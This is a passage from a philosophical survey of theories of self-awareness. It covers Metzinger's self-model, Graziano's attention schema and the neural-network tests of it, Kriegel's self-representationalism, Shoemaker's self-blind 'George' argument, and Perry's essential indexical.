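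The brain also models other people and things, so he has to explain why this model becomes the centre of a person's world. He answers that it alone receives constant input from inside the body, from the muscles, the viscera and the organs of balance. Some of the input may come from the brain itself. At least 20 per cent of people born without a limb feel a phantom of it, which suggests that part of the body model is innate.

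### Transparency

Metzinger himself raises the obvious objection that a system could put a model of itself at the centre of its model of the world without any sense of being someone. A robot that tests its actions in an internal simulation may be such a system.

He answers that most of the human self-model is transparent. He calls a representation transparent if the system has access to what it represents but not to the fact that it is a representation. Someone looking at a red book experiences the book, but does not experience it as a representation in her brain. Other conscious states are opaque, so the person can tell that they are representations. For example, a lucid dreamer knows that she is dreaming, and someone planning a holiday knows that she is only thinking about it.

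He suggests that the brain may form its perceptual representations so quickly and reliably that introspection, which is slower, cannot detect the earlier stages. There was no selection pressure to change this, because an animal that runs from a predator gains nothing by knowing that it is relying on a model of the predator.

The same applies to the self-model. A person who cannot recognise it as a model takes its content to be herself, and so seems to be in direct contact with herself. Metzinger therefore accepts much of the Heidelberg School's view. He cites Frank for the idea that people are acquainted with themselves before they reflect, and agrees that conceptual self-knowledge would be circular without some such basis. But he thinks this acquaintance only *seems* direct. Frank denied that basic self-awareness represents anything, though if the self-model is transparent, it would seem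 that way to him even if he were wrong.

Philosophers have also called the mind transparent in almost the opposite sense, meaning that nothing in it is hidden from introspection. Metzinger thinks neurology has refuted this. Patients with Anton's syndrome, for example, are blind but deny it, and cannot discover the mistake by introspection.

### The arrow from subject to object

A person usually experiences herself as related to something. She may be hearing the refrigerator behind her, or deciding to get some juice. Metzinger attributes this to what he calls the phenomenal model of the intentionality relation, "intentionality" being the philosophers' word for the way mental states are directed at things. He compares this model to an arrow that points from the self-model to an object. When a woman looks at a book, his account runs roughly as follows:

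1. Her brain represents the book, and because she cannot recognise the representation as one, there simply seems to be a book in front of her.
2. Her brain also represents her, and for the same reason she simply seems to be there.
3. It represents a relation between the two, in a simplified form that leaves out the light and her visual cortex.
4. She therefore experiences herself as someone who is seeing a book with her own eyes.

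So the brain also represents the subject-object relation that people experience. Zahavi thinks that an object can appear only to a subject who is not an object in that experience. Metzinger can agree that the subject doesn't appear as an object, because it appears as the one experiencing the object. But he thinks that this subject is as much a part of the model's content as the object is.

He describes introspection as the arrow pointing back at the self-model. The woman then experiences herself as someone attending to herself, and the one who attends is still at the tail of the arrow. This suggests why the self seems elusive when people look for it. *Attention, self, and conscious self-monitoring*, which applies global workspace theory, has a simpler explanation. It identifies the self with lasting contexts that shape a person's experience, and the theory defines contexts as unconscious.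 But this makes the self elusive by definition, whereas the arrow at least shows how a search for it would fail.

Metzinger predicts that if a conscious system's self-model became fully opaque and nothing else changed, the system would lose its sense of being someone. He also predicts that if the arrow from self to object collapsed, the system might still have experiences, but not from a first-person perspective. He thinks this may already happen in complete depersonalisation, in which people lose the sense of being a self. The prediction about opacity is harder to test, because nobody knows how to make a self-model opaque. Believing his theory isn't enough, since he admits that people who understand intellectually that the self they experience is a model still experience themselves as before.

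### The attention schema

The Princeton neuroscientist Michael Graziano began with the problem of how the brain controls attention. The brain cannot process every signal thoroughly, so signals compete for its resources, and attention is the process by which some of them win. In *The attention schema theory*, Graziano and Webb (2015) propose that the brain controls attention using a simplified model of it, the attention schema, much as it controls the limbs using a model of the body. In their theory, the content of this model leads people to conclude that they have subjective experience.

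Graziano (2020), in *Consciousness and the attention schema*, explains this by comparing attention with an arm. A woman with her eyes closed can say that her arm is raised because her brain has a model of the arm, her thinking has access to part of the model, and she can put part of what she thinks into words. Each stage loses some detail. The model covers the arm's shape and inertia but not its proteins or muscle attachments. As far as anyone knows, the brain has no model of its own blood flow, so she can't report on it by introspection.

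The attention schema likewise leaves out neurons and competing signals. It represents attention as something that moves from one thing to another, takes hold of each and enables a person to understand it and respond. Graziano thinks people are describing this when they talk about awareness. He doesn't claim that the schema accounts for everything in consciousness. When someone says "I am aware of the hamburger", the schema supplies the information behind "am aware of", while other models supply the information behind "I" and "the hamburger".

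In a reply to an article by Graziano and his colleagues, Metzinger called the attention schema a special case of his arrow, because people also experience themselves as choosing a goal or grasping a concept. He added that reports of awareness without a subject or an object refute the theory.

If awareness is a model of attention, the two should normally go together, and when people attend to something without being aware of it, they should lose control of that attention. Wilterson and Graziano (2021), in *The attention schema theory in a neural network agent*, cite experiments with this result. A stimulus that someone is unaware of can still attract her attention, but she cannot then hold her attention on it, or suppress it if it is a distraction. Other theories can explain this too. If consciousness makes information available across the brain, as global workspace theorists think, people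 should have trouble directing attention to things they are unaware of.

### Teaching a network to catch

Wilterson and Graziano tested the claim about control with a small neural network that played a game of catch. A ball fell down a ten-by-ten grid, changing direction at an unpredictable point, and the network moved a paddle along the bottom row to catch it. At each step, every square without the ball had a 50 per cent chance of turning black like the ball, which made the ball very hard to find. A three-by-three window, the network's "spotlight" of attention, removed this noise, and the network had to learn to keep the window over the ball. The attention schema was a second grid that showed only where the window was.

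They trained the network five times from different random starting points, with 150,000 games each time. With the schema, it scored about 3.5 out of a possible 5 points for tracking the ball and 0.8 out of 2 for catching it. When they blanked out the schema after training, the scores fell sharply. The drop is weak evidence, because a network that has learned to rely on an input will do badly without it. So they also trained networks that never had a schema, and these scored only about 0.4 for tracking, even though the main grid contained the information they needed by showing the window as a patch without noise. But Wilterson and Graziano acknowledge that a larger network, or more training, might have learned the task without a schema.

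Piefke, Doerig and colleagues (2024), in *Computational characterization of the role of an attention schema*, tested whether a network could develop a schema itself. Their second grid contained a black square that the network could move independently of the window. The network learned to track the ball with a score of 3.74 out of 4, but scored only 0.93 when the square moved at random. Another network could identify the window's position from the square's position alone 61 per cent of the time, compared with 1.6 per cent by chance. The square only partly indicated where the window was, yet a network with an exact copy of the window's position did no better. The square helped most at intermediate levels of noise, when the main grid gave the least indication of the window's position.

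Piefke and colleagues conclude that an attention schema can emerge through learning. But they made this easier by giving the network a tool for tracking attention, which it had to learn to use but did not have to invent. That tool, the square, was the same size as the window, began each game in the same position and moved down at the same speed. Even when it moved sideways at random, it revealed the window's position 40 per cent of the time.

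More recent studies use transformers, the networks behind today's chatbots, which use "attention" to give some parts of the input more weight than others. Farrell, Ziman and Graziano (2024), in *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks*, trained networks to classify pictures and some of them also to predict their own attention. Those that learned to predict their attention were better at telling another network's real attention patterns from scrambled ones, and their own patterns were easier for other networks to recognise. Pairs of them were also better at painting a scene together. Saxena, Jurado Ruiz and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Schema-based Attention Control (ASAC)*, added a module that matches a transformer's attention to a limited set of learned patterns and uses the result to adjust the transformer's attention. They report faster learning,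 higher accuracy and better performance on noisy images.

All this supports the claim that a model of attention is useful. *Artificial Intelligence as an Opportunity for the Science of Consciousness* (2025) accepts this but adds that such studies don't explain in general when subjectivity arises. *Towards full-stack functionalist theories of consciousness* (2026) points out that Graziano first infers from the benefits for control that the brain models its attention, and then infers that this model is also the source of people's judgements that they are aware. The networks provide evidence only for the first inference. None of them made judgements about awareness, and the schema in the 2021 experiment was an accurate map of the window, so it could not have misled the network about its own attention.

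*From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) suggests that an AI system with an attention schema, when asked what it is, might answer, "I feel like I have a mind that is focusing on your words". According to Graziano's theory, the system would be reporting the content of its schema, as people do. But a chatbot could also produce this sentence by imitating human writers, so the answer alone would not show that a system has a schema.

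### Seeming non-physical

The greatest strength of these self-model theories is that they predict that people will find themselves elusive and think of their awareness as non-physical, whether or not it is. Someone who examines his own awareness and reports finding nothing with parts, weight or a location may be accurately describing how it seems to him. But if a purely physical system with the right kind of self-model would give the same description, his description is not evidence that he is more than such a system. It isn't evidence that he is one either, since an immaterial soul would presumably also find itself immaterial.

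This undermines appeals to how the self seems, but it doesn't refute every argument for an immaterial or transcendent self. Śaṅkara also argued that whatever sees must be distinct from what it sees. Anyone who rejects his conclusion still has to find the mistake in the argument, even if a self-model explains why so many people find the conclusion attractive.

Graziano's explanation also has a gap, because a model can leave out physical details without representing something as non-physical. The model of the arm leaves out proteins, yet people don't conclude that their arms are non-physical. Graziano could reply that people can see and touch their arms, and that the arm model includes shape and inertia, whereas the attention schema depicts something that has neither. This would explain why awareness doesn't seem to be made of anything in particular. Perhaps people then infer that it is made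 of something non-physical, but that inference may depend as much on their culture or philosophy as on the schema.

Metzinger also proposes an explanation of why people attribute consciousness to a self. He thinks that consciousness is a property of the brain's whole model of the world, but that the brain represents it as belonging to individuals within that world. His evidence is that a dreamer experiences the other people in her dream as conscious, often even after realising that she is dreaming, but never experiences the dream itself as conscious. So somebody can seem to be conscious when nobody is there. But the dreamer experiences these characters as other people, and it doesn't follow that a person could be wrong in the same way about herself.

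### Whose illusion?

The main objection to self-model theories is that a model has to appear to someone, just as a map needs a reader. If a person mistakes a model for herself, there must already be a subject who makes the mistake, and that subject must be aware of something before the model can mislead her. The theory would then presuppose the self-awareness it was meant to explain. Henrich had made the same objection to theories that explain self-awareness as reflection.

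Metzinger argues that the self could not be anyone's illusion. Only something that can have knowledge can be right or wrong, and he denies that anyone inside the system looks at the system's self-model and misreads it. He concedes that his talk of people confusing themselves with their self-models is a metaphor that contains a logical mistake. Literally, a system uses a model of itself and has no information that it is using a model.

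This is a good answer to the objection that a model needs a reader. Philip's brain can use its model of his arm to control movement without anyone inside him looking at the model. But a critic can accept this and still ask why the model's content appears at all, when it could guide behaviour without appearing. Transparency alone can't explain why it appears. A robot's battery reading doesn't indicate that it is a reading, and the robot can't find this out, yet few people would conclude that the robot has a sense of being someone.

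Metzinger would reply that his theory is about conscious representations, and the battery reading isn't one. The self-model has to be part of a unified model of the world, and its content must appear as present now. He lists seven such features of conscious experience, but doesn't claim that together they define it. His theory therefore explains, at most, how a system that is already conscious comes to experience itself as someone. Sartre and Dignāga could accept much of this, because they too denied that there is a self behind experience. They would add that the experience is aware of itself, which the theory neither explains nor rules out.

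Graziano lists Rosenthal, Gennaro and Carruthers among the critics who object that he explains how a machine comes to think and say that it is conscious, but not how a brain is conscious. He replies that a person has attention, but thinks and says she has an inner experience with no physical details. He thinks that the attention schema, like the model of the arm, needs no audience.

Wilterson and Graziano support this by arguing that whatever people believe about themselves must come from information in their brains, or they could not think it or say it. They call awareness a caricature of attention, and prefer this word to "illusion" because a caricature depicts something real. They answer "yes and no" to the question of whether their own network is conscious. The network has a simple version of the information that, in their view, leads people to believe they are conscious, but it cannot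 report this information.

Their premise is plausible, but it does not show that people are wrong about having experiences. A woman's belief that her arm is raised also comes from a model in her brain, and that belief is usually correct. Graziano can reply that the model of awareness also represents something real, namely attention, but this answers his critics only if there is nothing else to explain. They think there is, because a pain hurts as well as attracting attention. To persuade them, he would have to show that the hurting is only something people believe about their pains, which experiments on the control of attention cannot do.

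## Positions between the two camps

Monitoring and self-model theorists explain self-awareness as one thing in the mind representing another. Phenomenologists deny that the most basic self-awareness divides into a subject and an object. Some philosophers accept part of each view. Franz Brentano and Uriah Kriegel think that a person's experience is an object of her awareness, but that this awareness belongs to the experience itself. Sydney Shoemaker thinks that a mind is a functional system, which a brain can realise, but he denies that people know their own minds by perceiving anything inside them.

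### Brentano on hearing a sound

Brentano wrote in 1874 that there is no unconscious consciousness. Kriegel (2016), in *Brentano's Dual-Framing Theory of Consciousness*, points out that Brentano used "conscious" in two senses, so the claim is not the tautology it sounds like. A person is conscious in the active sense when she is conscious of something, and a thing is conscious in the passive sense when somebody is conscious of it. Brentano meant that nobody is ever in a state of consciousness without being aware of that state. Rosenthal's Transitivity Principle is much the same claim.

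Rosenthal explains our awareness of a mental state by a second state, while Brentano locates that awareness in the first state itself. On Brentano's account, when a woman hears a trumpet, the sound is the primary object of her hearing, and the hearing is its own secondary object. She needs no further act to be aware of her hearing, so Fichte's regress of acts cannot begin.

Brentano's readers disagree about how one act can be both an awareness of a sound and an awareness of hearing it. Mark Textor thinks the act contains the two as parts. He compares it to painting one man hitting another. The painter paints the first man only once, and painting him is part of painting the blow. Kriegel thinks the two are strictly identical. On his view, "awareness of a trumpet" and "awareness of an awareness of a trumpet" describe a single mental state, just as "the morning star" and "the evening star" both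 describe Venus. He cites Brentano's remark that we divide the hearing into two only in thought, when we consider it in relation to two different objects.

Kriegel admits that this raises a difficulty. If some feature of a conscious state makes both descriptions fit, then that feature is what makes the state conscious, and the theory hasn't identified it. If nothing does, the theory is mysterious. Armstrong's lorry driver raises a further problem if he saw the road without being aware of seeing it. His seeing would fit the first description but not the second, so the two could not describe the same property. Brentano denied that there are any unconscious mental acts, and Kriegel's interpretation commits him to that denial.

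### A state that represents itself

Kriegel's own theory allows for unconscious mental states, so he has to explain what makes the others conscious. *Précis of Subjective consciousness* (2011) gives his answer, which is that a state is conscious if and only if it represents itself in the right way. His argument, which *Subjektivität und Selbstrepräsentationalismus* quotes from his 2009 book, has three steps:

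1. If a state is conscious, the person who has it is aware of it.
2. To be aware of a state, she must represent it.
3. The state itself must do this representing, so a conscious state represents itself.

Gertler (2012) argues in *Conscious states as objects of awareness* that Kriegel has not established step 1, and that his theory's main benefits don't depend on it. Frank rejects step 2 because he thinks basic self-awareness represents nothing. Rosenthal rejects step 3.

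Kriegel (2007), in *The Same-Order Monitoring Theory of Consciousness*, defends step 3 by arguing that people are aware of their experiences immediately. Like Rosenthal, he thinks a person's anxiety does not become conscious merely because she infers that she is anxious. But he argues that two-state theories make awareness indirect in another way. If a woman's perception of a tree causes a further state that represents the perception, a causal process comes between the perception and her awareness of it. Rosenthal can reply that her awareness only has to *seem* immediate, which it will if she doesn't notice the process.

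McClelland (2016) reports in *Can self-representationalism explain away the apparent irreducibility of consciousness?* that Kriegel also wants to explain how conscious experience arises from physical processes in the brain. This aim makes self-representation harder to explain. According to Kriegel, naturalistic theories of representation require a causal relation between a representation and what it represents, and a state cannot cause itself. It also cannot cause one of its own parts. For example, somebody who is glad that the weather is nice must believe that it is nice, but her gladness doesn't cause the belief, because the belief is already part of being glad.

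His solution is to divide the state into two parts, one of which can cause the other. He compares them to two features of a boiled egg, which is hard because somebody boiled it. Suppose a woman is looking at a blue sky:

1. One part of her mental state, which Kriegel labels M◊, represents the sky.
2. Another part, M\*, represents M◊.
3. A process in her brain integrates the two parts into a single state, M, much as the brain combines the colour and the sound of a car into the perception of one car.
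4. M\* now represents the whole of M by representing M◊, just as a painting can represent a cabinet by representing its front door.
5. Since M\* is part of M, M represents itself through one of its parts, and the woman is aware of her experience of the sky.

Without step 3, the theory would differ from Rosenthal's only in using the name "conscious state" for the pair instead of for one member of it. Kriegel compares the whole to the state of Hawaii, which would cease to exist if its government dissolved for good, even though the islands would still be there. He adds that the difference should be testable, because an integrated state should have effects that two separate states would not.

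Kriegel applies this to a case that Charles Siewert imagined, in which a person with blindsight can prompt herself to judge what is in her blind field, and then to make judgements about those judgements. She might have an unconscious visual state and a higher-order judgement about it, but in Kriegel's theory her seeing remains unconscious because the two are not integrated. He has proposed elsewhere that the brain integrates such states by synchronising the neurons involved, and researchers could look for this synchrony in conscious vision and in blindsight. Synchrony might be evidence that the two parts are joined, but it would not explain why joining them should make the seeing conscious. Kriegel's complaint about immediacy also applies to his own theory, since he divided the state so that one part could cause the other.

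Step 4 is even more doubtful. Kriegel thinks that someone who sees the front of an apple thereby sees the apple, and he relies on the principle that whatever represents a highly integrated part of something indirectly represents the whole. But a photograph of a single cell from a woman's liver represents something highly integrated into her body, and it isn't a picture of her. *Indirect representation and the self-representational theory of consciousness* also offers counterexamples to this principle.

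Kriegel himself mentions the worry that what a state represents only indirectly may not strictly appear in consciousness. This seems to me the most damaging problem, because someone who sees a cabinet's door does not see its back. If M\* directly represents only the part of the experience that is about the sky, then the woman's awareness of her experience is like the back of the cabinet. Yet self-representation was supposed to reveal that awareness to her.

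Frank objects that Kriegel has reintroduced the gap he set out to close, because M\* and M◊ are still two things, one of which represents the other. Frank adds that M\* would have to be aware of M as *itself*, which it could do only if it were already acquainted with itself, so the Heidelberg circle returns. Kriegel can answer that M\* doesn't have to recognise anything, because the woman is the one who is aware, and she is aware by being in the whole state. This is a fair reply to the charge of circularity, but it doesn't remove the gap, and Kriegel's theory is closer to Rosenthal's than the phrase "a state that represents itself" suggests.

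### What counts as an object

Kriegel doesn't regard the gap as a fault, because he thinks that awareness of something is always awareness of an object. He says he can make no sense of non-objectifying awareness. O’Conaill (2022), in *Subjectivity and Non-Objectifying Awareness*, argues that he and Zahavi mean different things by "object". For Kriegel, an object is whatever a person's awareness is about. Zahavi uses the word for things that appear to her in a particular way, which O'Conaill sets out in four conditions:

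- The thing appears as one thing with various features.
- It appears as the same thing through different phases of experience.
- It appears to have more features than the person is now experiencing.
- She could, in principle, experience those further features later.

A table meets all four conditions. It has a colour and a shape, it remains the same table as she walks around it, and it has an underside that she could bend down to see. A feeling of embarrassment can also meet them when she looks back on it and asks when it began, or whether she was also angry. But while she is simply embarrassed, she doesn't experience the feeling as a separate thing to explore. Zahavi compares the experiences we live through to waves in a stream rather than the wagons of a train.

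Kriegel and Zahavi could therefore both be right. The woman's embarrassment may be an object in the sense that she is aware of it, without appearing to her as an object. Critics complain that phenomenologists describe such awareness almost entirely in negative terms, such as "immediate" and "non-conceptual". O'Conaill tries to describe it positively, as an encounter with features unfolding in time. On this account, the woman would be aware of the felt qualities of her embarrassment without being aware of a thing that has them. This description doesn't exclude a brain state that represents itself, as long as the state doesn't represent itself as one item among others.

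### Sets that contain themselves

A state that represents itself avoids the regress of acts, but Jordan (2017), in *Representation and regress*, argues that it leads to a regress of contents. Szangolies describes the same problem, which he takes from the philosopher Kenneth Williford. It runs roughly as follows:

1. A conscious state represents all of its own representational properties.
2. One of these properties is that it represents itself.
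3. So it also represents that it represents itself, which is a further property for it to represent, and so on without end.
4. So its content is infinite, and a finite mind could not have it.

The obvious reply is to deny step 1. Jordan considers five ways of avoiding the regress and rejects them all, but it is hard to see why a state that represents itself must represent everything about itself. A painter, for example, can include the canvas she is working on in a picture of her studio, as a small blurred rectangle, without painting another rectangle inside it.

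Williford replies that an infinite structure can be harmless, and he uses set theory to show how. In standard set theory, mathematicians build every set from sets they already have, starting from the empty set. The Axiom of Foundation implies that no set can contain itself (Goertzel 2011). Non-well-founded set theories replace this axiom. According to *Non-well-founded set theory*, Dmitry Mirimanoff began studying non-well-founded sets in papers from 1917 to 1920, but they had few applications until Peter Aczel published his theory of "hypersets" in 1988.

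As a simple illustration, let an experience of the sky be a set *E* whose members are the sky and *E* itself:

*E* = {sky, *E*}

If we replace the *E* on the right with what it equals, we get {sky, {sky, *E*}}, then {sky, {sky, {sky, *E*}}}, and so on forever. But the first equation already specifies the whole set, and in Aczel's theory exactly one set satisfies it. The set therefore doesn't depend on completing the substitutions, whereas each act in Fichte's regress depends on the next one to make it self-aware.

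This also answers step 4, because a finite system can store a structure that unfolds without end. A programmer can make a list whose second entry is the list itself. For that entry, the computer stores the list's address in memory instead of making infinitely many copies. But nobody thinks the list is aware of itself, and containing something isn't the same as representing it. Williford's sets show that a self-representing state is possible. They don't show that any brain state has this structure, or that having it would make a state conscious. In *Representationalisms*, he sees no obvious reason why representations of this kind could not be unconscious.

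### Acquaintance without representation

Williford now thinks that a person is acquainted with her experiences. Bertrand Russell used "acquaintance" for direct awareness of a thing, as opposed to knowledge of truths about it. Acquaintance requires its object to exist, so people can represent unicorns but can't be acquainted with them. A woman who is acquainted with her pain must therefore have a pain, which avoids the problem of higher-order thoughts about missing states. Acquaintance also avoids the regress of contents, because it has no content that could be incomplete.

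The dental patients who report pain without a working nerve are harder to explain. An acquaintance theorist can say that the patients were acquainted with their fear and the vibration of the drill, and mistook these for pain. Rosenthal would reply that what they felt was exactly like pain to them. If so, either they were in pain, or acquaintance did not reveal what they were feeling.

In *Self-representationalism, phenomenology and the hard problem*, Williford argues that when a pain appears, people are also aware of what the pain appears to. If that is neither a little person in the head nor a soul, he thinks the natural conclusion is that it is the stream of consciousness itself. Consciousness would then appear to itself, as Sartre and Dignāga thought. Armstrong would reject the starting point, because he found only the pain when he introspected. Frank would accept most of the conclusion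 but would not call this self-awareness a relation, whereas Williford thinks that consciousness relates to itself as well as to other things.

Acquaintance theorists also have to explain how a brain could be acquainted with anything. They can't adopt a causal theory of representation, because acquaintance isn't representation. Williford answers that consciousness knows itself only incompletely. Acquaintance may seem simple because introspection doesn't reveal its structure, in which case its apparent simplicity isn't evidence against physicalism. This removes an objection but doesn't explain what the structure is.

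### Shoemaker against inner perception

Shoemaker agreed with the phenomenologists that self-awareness is not perception of an inner object, but he reached this conclusion as a functionalist. Functionalists define a mental state by its causes and effects, including its connections with other mental states. A belief that it is raining, for instance, is a state that typically results from seeing rain and leads people who want to stay dry to take umbrellas.

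Notre Dame's *A guide to Shoemaker’s ‘Self-knowledge and inner sense’* (2004) describes an experiment Shoemaker proposed. You hold both hands in front of your face and move your attention from one to the other, then try to move it from your visual *experience* of one hand to your experience of the other. Shoemaker thought you would do the same thing both times, which suggests that attending to a visual experience is just attending to what you see. The argument works less well for pains and itches, because there is no outside object to attend to. He suggested that they are also perceptions, but of conditions in the body.

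A defender of inner perception can give up the idea of inner objects and say only that people detect facts about their minds. Shoemaker calls this the broad perceptual model. It holds that mental states cause people's beliefs about them, and that the states could exist even if nobody had such beliefs. In *Self-knowledge and “inner sense.” Lecture II*, Shoemaker (1996) rejects both this model and the opposite view, which he calls Cartesian, that a mind is completely transparent to itself. He accepts that people sometimes have mental states they don't know about, but denies that the connection between having mental states and knowing about them is merely causal.

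### The man who could not look inside

Shoemaker's main argument concerns a man called George, who is self-blind. George is as intelligent and rational as anyone else, and he has the concept of belief. But he has no introspective access to his beliefs and can learn about them only as other people could, by observing his behaviour or studying his brain. The argument, which Byrne and Paul (2015), in *Shoemaker on self-blindness*, set out in detail, goes like this:

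1. If people know their beliefs by a kind of perception, George is possible, because a rational person can lack any particular sense, just as a rational person can be blind.
2. George understands that there is something wrong with saying "It's raining, but I don't believe it's raining". Both halves could be true, but nobody can sensibly assert them together. Philosophers call this Moore's paradox, after G. E. Moore.
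3. Because he is rational, he avoids saying such things.
4. He also realises that he should give the same answer to "Do you believe that it's raining?" as to "Is it raining?" So he answers by looking out of the window.
5. By continuing in this way, he behaves exactly like someone who knows his own beliefs.
6. If he could still be self-blind, we couldn't be sure that the rest of us are not self-blind too.
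7. That is absurd, so George is not self-blind, and people do not know their beliefs by a kind of perception.

Step 5 has to cover more than answers to questions. Winokur (2022) quotes Shoemaker's observation that people who work together tell each other what they believe and want, so that each can predict what the other will do and correct the other's mistakes. George can understand why this is useful as well as anyone, so he will volunteer remarks about his beliefs.

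Nichols and Stich think that a separate mechanism has to copy the belief that the shop is shut to produce the belief *I believe that the shop is shut*. Shoemaker thinks that no mechanism is needed. On the view he published in 2009, which MIT's *Rationalism* (2015) summarises, a rational person who has the concept of belief and believes that the shop is shut thereby believes that she believes it. Her belief about the shop is part of her belief about herself. So nobody can be wrong in thinking that she believes something. When someone sincerely claims a belief that her behaviour contradicts, Shoemaker says that she has two contradictory beliefs.

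### Is George only pretending?

Byrne and Paul doubt that George could always behave normally. Suppose the cat comes in soaking wet and the forecast is for rain, but George notices that he is leaving without an umbrella, carrying papers that rain would ruin. He has good evidence that it is raining, but his behaviour is good evidence that he doesn't believe it. He would be puzzled where other people would not be. Shoemaker replied that George must also consider what evidence he has. If he knows that he has strong evidence of rain, he should conclude that he believes it is raining and has just forgotten his umbrella.

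But having evidence means believing it, so George can use Shoemaker's reply only if he knows he believes the cat is wet, which a self-blind man doesn't know. Shoemaker could say that George finds out by the method in step 4, asking himself whether the cat *is* wet. That would solve the problem if the method gives him knowledge of his beliefs and not just a rule about what to say.

Byrne and Paul also press this point. George may have found a way to fake self-knowledge, and Shoemaker was not a behaviourist, so he can't equate behaving like someone who knows with knowing. This objection seems too strong. If George says he believes it is raining, means it and is reliably right, it would be odd to deny that he knows what he believes. But it doesn't follow that he has what Shoemaker said he lacked. In *Shoemaker, Self-Blindness and Moore's Paradox* (2003), Amy Kind argues that Shoemaker confuses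 self-knowledge with introspective awareness. George may know his beliefs without being introspectively aware of them, in which case he is still self-blind.

The argument also doesn't show that ordinary people use George's method. People with red-green colour blindness use other cues to apply the words "red" and "green", and many don't discover their condition until somebody tests them. Byrne and Paul observe that this doesn't show that nobody has normal colour vision. Rational people might likewise have an inner sense and use George's method as a backup.

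Parrott (2017), in *Self-blindness and self-knowledge*, accepts for the sake of argument that self-blindness is impossible, but thinks the best explanation still treats a person's mental states as wholly distinct from her beliefs about them. Notre Dame asks whether it is in the nature of beliefs that rational people know about them, as Shoemaker thought, or whether nobody counts as having the *concept* of belief unless she can apply it to herself. In the second case, the argument would show something about the concept rather than about beliefs.

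Shoemaker also argued from the way people change their minds. A rational person who discovers that her beliefs conflict tries to remove the conflict, and he thought she could do this only if she knew what she believed. Critics answer that a brain could remove the conflict automatically. Shoemaker's side replies that people also take deliberate steps, such as carrying out an experiment, which make sense only given what they think they believe. Fricke rejects the argument in *Reasoning and self-Knowledge*, and an everyday case supports him. A woman who thinks her train leaves at nine sees a timetable that says ten. She can wonder when the train leaves and go to ask somebody without needing to think about her own beliefs.

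### From beliefs to pains

George can answer questions about his beliefs by thinking about the world, but it is less clear that he could do this for other mental states. MIT gives the example of somebody who says that going for a run would be the most desirable thing to do, but that she doesn't want to. Many people could say this truthfully, so George can't find out what he wants just by asking what would be desirable.

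Shoemaker needed a different argument for pain. Suppose a man has pains but no introspective access to them. If he finds them unpleasant without knowing it, he may fetch an aspirin but can't say why, and Shoemaker doubted that he would be acting on his dislike of the pain. If the pains are unpleasant but he doesn't find them so, they hurt without hurting him, which Shoemaker considered nonsense. And if they are not unpleasant at all, they are presumably not pains. Shoemaker accepted that a wounded soldier may not notice his pain until the battle is over, because self-blindness would be a complete inability rather than an occasional lapse.

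Being in pain plausibly involves wanting the pain to stop, but wanting this differs from knowing that one is in pain. A dog with a thorn in its paw wants relief but may have no beliefs about its own mind. Phenomenologists think the dog's pain still involves some self-awareness. Shoemaker's argument leaves that question open because he considered only creatures with the concept of pain.

Visual experience raises a further problem. Imagine a self-blind woman, who can see but has no introspective access to how things look to her. She stands before a white wall lit by a red lamp. If she knows about the lamp, she can judge correctly that the wall is white. Without knowing about the lighting, neither she nor anyone else would know what colour the wall is, but other people could say that it looks red and she could not. Shoemaker concluded that she doesn't have visual experiences in the sense that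 we do. An objection from Notre Dame is that the case shows only that other people could detect her self-blindness, not that self-blindness is impossible.

Shoemaker also seems to reason in opposite directions. George's behaviour shows no signs of self-blindness, so Shoemaker concludes that he has self-knowledge. When the woman's behaviour does show such signs, he concludes instead that she lacks the experience. It is hard to see what he would count as self-blindness. He could reply, as a functionalist might, that having visual experiences partly *consists in* being able to report how things look. But his argument about experience would then depend on functionalism, and it wouldn't persuade anyone who thinks that a pain or a red appearance is more than its causes and effects.

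### A physical mind without an inner object

Shoemaker's position weakens the inference from "the self is never an object to itself" to "the self is not physical". Wittgenstein and Anscombe had already refused to draw that inference, and Shoemaker adds an explanation of how a physical creature could know its own beliefs. The creature needs states that play the role of beliefs, the ability to reason, and the concept of belief. None of these is an inner object or obviously requires more than a brain. If Shoemaker is right, the knower could be a physical organism even if Śaṅkara is correct that no inner sense reveals it.

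The explanation also implies that an engineer could not bring Winfield's robot any closer to knowing its own beliefs by adding a better battery gauge or a monitor for the gauge. The robot would need to have beliefs, reason about them and understand what a belief is. Even then, it would have only the self-knowledge that George has. A phenomenologist could accept all of this and still ask whether the robot's states felt like anything to it, and Shoemaker's arguments about pain and vision are too weak to settle that question.

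George's method also assumes that he can think of himself as himself. He can learn that it is raining by looking out of the window. But to conclude "I believe that it's raining", he must already be able to think "I", which he could not learn from the weather.

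## Recognising oneself as oneself

In *Contributions to the Analysis of the Sensations*, the physicist Ernst Mach describes climbing into an omnibus after a tiring night on the train and seeing what he took to be another man getting in at the far end. He wondered who this shabby schoolmaster was, then realised that he was facing a large mirror. He remarked that he evidently knew the look of his profession better than his own. As a young man he had made the same mistake in the street, when two angled mirrors outside a shop showed him the profile of a face he found repulsive.

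On the omnibus, Mach was looking at himself and thinking about himself, so the subject and the object of his awareness were the same man. Zahavi concludes in *Embodied subjectivity and objectifying self-consciousness* that self-awareness also requires this identity to be manifest to the subject. If he is right, a system can monitor itself without being aware of itself. Winfield's robot registers the charge in its own battery, but nothing in its program registers that the battery is its own.

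### Why no description replaces "I"

The sentence "Mach believed that he was shabby" is ambiguous. It is true in one sense, because Mach believed it of the man in the mirror, who was Mach, but false in another, because he would not have said "I am shabby". The philosopher Hector-Neri Castañeda noticed this ambiguity in the 1960s and introduced the forms "he\*" and "she\*" for the second sense, which English can also express with "he himself" and "she herself". A thought of the second kind is called a first-person thought, or a thought *de se*.

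Perry (1979), in *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, gives the best-known example. He once followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack, until he realised that he was that shopper. He then stopped and rearranged the sack in his own cart. He had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess. What he came to believe was "I am making a mess", and he argues that no other way of picking him out can replace the "I":

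1. Take any name or description *a* that fits Perry. He could believe that *a* is making a mess without believing that he is *a*.
2. Without that further belief, he would have no reason to stop and look in his own cart.
3. The belief "I am making a mess" gives him a reason without any further belief about who he is.
4. So it is a different belief from the belief that *a* is making a mess.

His own name works no better than a description. "John Perry is making a mess" seems to explain why he stopped, but only because we assume he knows that he is John Perry. If he thought he was Charles de Gaulle, "de Gaulle is making a mess" would explain it equally well. Descriptions can also be false of him. Suppose he thought of himself as the only bearded philosopher in a Safeway store west of the Mississippi, but had forgotten that he had shaved and was in a different supermarket. His belief about the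 bearded philosopher would be false, but he would still be right that he himself was making a mess.

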